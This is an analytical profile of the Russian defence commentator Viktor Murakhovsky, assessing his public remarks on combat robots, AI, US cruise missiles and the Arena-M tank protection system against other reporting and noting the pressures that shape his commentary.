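# Viktor Murakhovsky: army officer, magazine editor and defence commentator

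## From army service to the magazine and the expert council

Viktor Murakhovsky (Виктор Мураховский) is a Russian military commentator, a retired colonel and the editor-in-chief of *Arsenal Otechestva* ("Arsenal of the Fatherland"), a magazine on weapons and the armed forces. He also sits on an expert council attached to the Military-Industrial Commission, the state body that coordinates defence policy between the government, the armed forces and the arms industry. He is useful to journalists because he is a former officer with official connections who is willing to speak on the record. Dimitri A. Simes consulted him for a Russian view of the future of arms control in *Are Russia and America Headed Toward Nuclear War*.

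His army career is much harder to describe than his present posts. A short biography in *Russian military experts hold staff exercise on repelling possible Ukrainian offensive*, a news story from the independent Russian outlet The Insider, calls him a former officer of the General Staff, the central command body of the Russian armed forces. It doesn't give his military school, branch of service, postings or year of retirement. Officers of many specialities serve on the General Staff, so the description doesn't show whether he planned operations, dealt with equipment or did something else. Simes and The Insider both give his rank as colonel, though both may be repeating how Murakhovsky introduces himself.

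Murakhovsky was editing the magazine by December 26, 2018, when the Russian state news agency quoted him on American cruise missiles and gave the magazine as his affiliation, in TASS's *Expert reviews strategic systems US brings close to Russia's borders* (2018). He may have taken the job well before that. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, gives him the same title in RIAC's *Experts*, under the spelling "Victor Murakhovsky". The Insider also gives him a looser affiliation as an expert with the Izborsk Club, a nationalist and conservative think tank.

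The seat on the expert council is probably less important than it sounds, though the commission itself is certainly powerful. Russia's arms industry is largely state-owned. Presidential decrees turned its factories into holdings between 2000 and 2003, and the state took a majority of the shares, according to *Russia's War Economy*, a study from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In 2006 the government set up a commission that appears to be the forerunner of the present one. Vladimir Putin has chaired the commission since 2014 and picks its members himself, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Unveils Key Figures Behind Russia's War Production*. The article also lists Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, among the commission's leaders, and describes the commission as responsible for military procurement and defence strategy.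 UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian outlet relaying material from Ukrainian intelligence, so it is not neutral, but who chairs the commission is public knowledge.

Murakhovsky's position is some way below that. The expert council advises the commission's board (in Russian, *kollegiya*), which is its standing working body. Council members can therefore give opinions on a weapons programme, but they have no vote on whether the state buys it. Putin hand-picked the commission's members, but that does not mean he chose the advisers. The Insider is the only one of these sources to mention Murakhovsky's membership, and it gives no date of appointment. If the membership is as described, he edits a magazine about weapons while advising the state body that oversees the industry making them, so he is not a disinterested observer of that body or the industry.

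He seems to have held both posts in the summer of 2026. The Insider lists them in the present tense in a story about a military exercise that Murakhovsky reported on July 2. The story doesn't give the year, but its earliest stored copy dates from 2026. Murakhovsky wrote on his Telegram channel that he had taken part in the command-and-staff exercise, called "Crimean Wake-Up", in which reserve and retired officers rehearsed the defence of Russian-annexed Crimea against a Ukrainian landing. He said the side playing Ukraine "acted unconventionally" and made heavy use of new detection and strike systems, which forced the Russian side onto the defensive.

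Murakhovsky posted a map with the announcement. Blue arrows on the map run towards Crimea from the direction of Odesa and the north-western Black Sea, and red positions cluster around Sevastopol, in the north and east of the peninsula, and near the Kerch Strait. The Insider interpreted the scenario as a modern operation with drones and long-range precision weapons rather than a massed landing in the style of the Second World War. It also thought the map was made with SGR Ravelin, a program that Russian security agencies use to draw a changing military situation over electronic maps. If so, the retired officers were using the agencies' own software, which hints at some official help, although The Insider names no organiser.

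## Public commentary on missiles, drones, robots and AI

English-language readers mostly encounter Murakhovsky's comments on weapons as a few lines in a news story, responding to an official's statement or a foreign newspaper report. He rarely gives evidence for them. Three date from 2016 to 2018, and the next are from 2025 and 2026. He runs a Telegram channel and has surely not been silent in between, so the gap probably reflects what foreign outlets chose to report.

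### Before February 2022

The earliest statement is also his only known remark on AI. In February 2016 Pavel Popov, a deputy defence minister, told the newspaper *Moskovsky Komsomolets* that Russian military institutions were working on combat robots able to act independently on the battlefield, in special units under one control system. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Army to Introduce New 'Robot Warriors'* (2016), Murakhovsky, whom the newspaper also quoted, confirmed that Russia was developing new robots but said there could be no serious "leap forward" in robotics until somebody had developed artificial intelligence. He added that robots were still making progress in the meantime, and that current tests of pattern-recognition algorithms might "show curious results". He didn't say who was running the tests or what the algorithms were meant to recognise.

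That was less enthusiastic than the minister's account, and it has held up fairly well. Pattern recognition proved hard. The Lancet-3, a Russian drone that flies into its target and explodes, can lock on to a target by itself. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russia and Ukraine both had trouble with such drones in 2024 and early 2025, and turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which a person steers through a long cable. Russia has since made progress and has probably used one fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a gradual move towards autonomous decisions at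 the front. But Murakhovsky gave no date and no definition of AI, so it's hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

Murakhovsky's quoted remarks on Popov's independent robots address only what is technically possible, not how much a machine should decide without a person. No statement by him has been found on that question, on automated command systems, or on the Unmanned Systems Force, the separate drone branch that Russia set up in November 2025. His role as an adviser to an arms-industry commission gives little indication of his views on these subjects.

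In January 2017 British media, citing a Western intelligence source, reported that Russia might soon send the Uran-9 to Syria for urban fighting. The Uran-9 is an uncrewed vehicle that looks like a small tank, weighs about 10 tons, and carries a 30 mm cannon and guided missiles. In response, Murakhovsky told the state news agency RIA Novosti it was "no secret" that Russia already had robots in Syria, and he named the mine-clearing Uran-6, the Soratnik and the Nerekhta. He did not rule out deployment of the Uran-9. Sputnik's *Russia Mulls Sending Uran-9 Combat Robots to Syria* (2017) carried his comments in English.

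As evidence, he cited Russian leaders' statements that the forces were testing new weapons in Syria before putting them into service. Outsiders had little other evidence. A year earlier, Sputnik and several Russian-language blogs had reported that ten Russian robots helped Syrian troops kill about 70 rebels in Latakia province without losing a man. Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) examined the origin of the story, which would have been the first successful use of combat robots in a war. The robots in that story were the Platform-M and the Argo, neither of which is on Murakhovsky's list.

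Murakhovsky was right not to rule out that the Uran-9 had been tested in Syria. Deputy Defence Minister Yuriy Borisov later confirmed that it had, as OODA Loop noted. Defense One's *Russia's Military Is Writing an Armed-Robot Playbook* (2019) reported that the tests did not go according to plan and that Russian forces at that point still had no unified concept for using robots. In October 2021 General Oleg Salyukov, the head of the ground forces, was still planning large-scale trials for the following year to decide how many to buy. Janes, the defence publisher, also reported that the ministry had yet to find a role for such an expensive machine if it was going to be lost in combat. Murakhovsky had been fairly open about such problems in 2017, saying that some systems had needed adjustment after Syria and that the makers had pulled some off the assembly line for troubleshooting.

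Two other things he said that day hold up less well. He doubted the British reports, saying that mainstream media often take material from Arabic-language social networks and present it as coming from intelligence sources. Igor Korotchenko, who edits the magazine *National Defense*, went further and suggested that the British defence ministry had organised the reports. Murakhovsky may be right about the media, but the robot did go to Syria, so the reports' main claim was correct. He also said that robots were making up for a shrinking Russian force, and that casualties had dropped dramatically compared with earlier conflicts. He gave no figures, and a smaller force would normally lose fewer people anyway, so any drop is weak evidence that robots saved lives.

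In December 2018, shortly after a statement by Vladimir Korolyov, the commander of the Russian navy, Murakhovsky told TASS that the United States was increasing the number of destroyers, cruisers and submarines armed with cruise missiles near Russia's borders. He put the US Navy's stock of Tomahawks, its long-range non-nuclear cruise missile, at 4,000 to 5,000 "according to different estimates", without naming the sources.

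There seems to be no official American total to compare with this estimate, but there are purchase figures. *Tomahawk missile*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, records that the US defence department bought 149 of them in 2016 for $202.3 million, or about $1.36 million each. At that rate the navy would need 27 to 34 years to buy 4,000 to 5,000. It has had the missile since the early 1980s, so the estimate isn't absurd. But orders vary a lot from year to year, and the stock excludes missiles the navy has fired or retired. It has fired them in every recent major American campaign, according to the reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*. The estimate is at most plausible, and nobody has confirmed it.

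Most of his technical detail is sound. The converted Ohio-class submarines can each carry 154 Tomahawks, as he said. He was also right to call the missile non-nuclear, because the navy had retired the nuclear version between 2010 and 2013, though in early 2018 it was reported to be considering a new nuclear-armed cruise missile. The one mistake, which may be the agency's, is that TASS gives a maximum of 122 Tomahawks for both Arleigh Burke destroyers and Ticonderoga cruisers. A Ticonderoga has 122 launch cells, but an Arleigh Burke has only 90 or 96. Real loads are lower still, as Murakhovsky noted, because the same cells also hold air-defence missiles.

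None of this shows whether American ships were gathering near Russia, because the stock is a worldwide total. Showing a build-up would require the number of ships and submarines within range of Russia on at least two dates, and TASS printed no such numbers from him. He also tied the Tomahawk to "prompt global strike", an American plan to hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour with non-nuclear weapons. He then conceded that the original plan was for hypersonic and ballistic missiles, and that the slower Tomahawk needs 60 minutes to reach its target. A missile slower than sound covers less than about 1,200 km in an hour, so it is a threat only from ships that are already close, and he hadn't shown that they were. Russian officials had claimed a build-up before he did, and he mostly added a description of the hardware.

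### Since February 2022

Murakhovsky's technical commentary of November 2025 on Arena-M, a system that Russia fits to tanks to shoot down incoming weapons, is his only clear criticism of a Russian arms industry product. It is also his only wartime statement to reach English-language readers in any detail, apart from his account of the Crimean staff exercise in July 2026. The American site Defence Blog reported the commentary first. Two Ukrainian outlets followed, Militarnyi with *Russia Fails to Adapt Arena-M Active Protection System to Intercept FPV Drones* and UNITED24 Media with Litnarovych's *After 30 Years in Development, Russia’s Cutting-Edge Arena-M APS Still Can’t Stop*. His words have therefore been relayed by several outlets, some of them hostile, but the two Ukrainian versions agree closely.

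Arena-M has a radar and 12 launchers around the turret. When a threat approaches, a launcher fires a small charge meant to shred it a few metres from the tank. The radar uses the Doppler effect. An object moving towards it shifts the frequency of the echo by 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the closing speed and *λ* is the radar's wavelength. A missile at 300 metres per second therefore produces ten times the shift of a drone at 30. Designers use this to filter out the ground, whose echo hardly shifts. But a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot flies through its camera, is small and slow and often keeps close to the ground, so the filter may discard its echo too.

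Murakhovsky wrote that engineers had tried to extend Arena-M to small drones but had met what he called a fundamental problem. He said the radar could not reliably detect small drones made of plastic and similar materials, which radio waves pass through, and could not distinguish them from the ground at short range. Nor could the software for tracking and prioritising targets cope with slow, erratic flight. "The necessary algorithmic solutions have not yet been created," he wrote. According to Litnarovych, he also warned that Russian armour would remain vulnerable to cheap drones without such protection.

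Andrey Tarasenko, a historian of military vehicles, thought this explanation was too lenient on the designers. He argued that a drone without a warhead is no danger to a tank, and a warhead always contains metal. If the radar misses the metal too, plastic can't be the reason, and the radar must be worse than Russian sources admit. This is a good objection to the part about materials but a weaker one to the part about speed, because a metal warhead approaching slowly at hedge height is still hard to distinguish from the hedge.

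The manufacturer, the KBM design bureau in Kolomna, agreed with Murakhovsky about speed. In December 2025 www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, reported on a KBM patent in which the designers explained that radars of this kind were built for fast targets and lose small drones, which are slow and reflect little. They proposed making the radar treat the drone as a fast target. According to UAS Vision's *Russian Patent for Active Protection Systems to FPV-Type Drone Threats*, the method detects the drone's spinning propellers. The blades move much faster than the drone itself, so they leave a distinctive Doppler trace even when the drone is barely moving. KBM could probably add the method to systems already in use. Patents take time to write and file, so KBM's engineers very likely knew this before Murakhovsky published, and he may well have heard it from them or from someone near them.

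On July 13, 2026, the state newspaper *Izvestia* described crews training with Arena-M tanks that had none of the usual welded cages against drones. About ten days later, such tanks took part in an assault towards Kramatorsk in which Russia lost at least nine tanks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia took the cages off its newest tanks* (2026). One Russian armour specialist saw no sign in the video that Arena-M had reacted. In *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV*, Vranic and Barton concluded from footage that tank number 133 had probably shot down a drone before other drones destroyed it. In August, Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone specialist, spoke to the unit that had attacked the same tank and said Arena-M had brought down seven drones before it ran out of charges. "Unfortunately, it works," he wrote, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s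 tank shield shot down seven drones* (2026).

By the summer of 2026 the radar could detect at least some FPV drones, so Murakhovsky's "not yet" no longer held, at least for one tank. It isn't known whether KBM had installed the method from the patent. His practical warning that Russian armour was exposed held up better, though partly for a reason he hadn't stressed, which is that the system runs out of ammunition. Twelve charges had stopped seven drones, and Putiata estimated that destroying each tank took 15 to 20. The commander also has to switch the system on when reconnaissance or a drone detector warns him. Once on, Arena-M fires by itself. It is about the closest Murakhovsky's known commentary comes to a machine that makes its own decisions in combat, and he discussed whether it could find the target.

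### How far to rely on the commentary

Murakhovsky has reasons to be careful about what he says. Kyiv Post's *Top Russian Milblogger Praises Ukraine Army, Predicts Kremlin Spring Offensive Will Fail* explains that under Article 207.3 of the Russian penal code, one of the speech laws of 2022, anyone who spreads "knowingly false information" about the armed forces risks up to 15 years in prison. He also has an advisory seat that he would presumably like to keep, and a magazine whose readers probably include people who design and buy weapons. These pressures don't prove that he softened any particular statement, but they make his silences hard to interpret. No instance of him criticising the defence ministry has come to light, but that is only weak evidence that he approves of how it is run.

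Russian analysts have some room to criticise equipment. *Is the Russian Military Adapting Effectively to the Drone Age?*, a *New York Times* article reposted by the Moscow think tank CAST, quotes the analyst Aleksandr Golts on the limits. Commentators who don't question the premise of the war get some leeway, but they "cannot blame the Kremlin directly", so they blame "military science". Murakhovsky's commentary on Arena-M fits this pattern. He blamed the current level of Russian radar technology, and neither Ukrainian outlet reports him blaming KBM's managers or the people who had promised mass production for years.

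Others have gone much further. Yury Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and the analyst Ruslan Pukhov published what amounted to an obituary of the tank, asking whether it was worth its price. In 2026 the pro-war blogger Podolyaka said openly that the Russian offensive had stalled. The NATO Defense College has published an essay on why the Russian regime tolerates, and even values, criticism from such bloggers. Murakhovsky looks cautious beside these critics. His complaint about one radar was a call for a better one, and it shouldn't earn him a reputation for independence.

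Murakhovsky has professional knowledge and probably good contacts. His commentary is most useful when he describes what a Russian weapon can't do, since an adviser to the arms industry has little to gain by inventing faults in its products. His claims about American intentions and low Russian casualties suit the official line, and he gave no figures to support them, so they need a second source.
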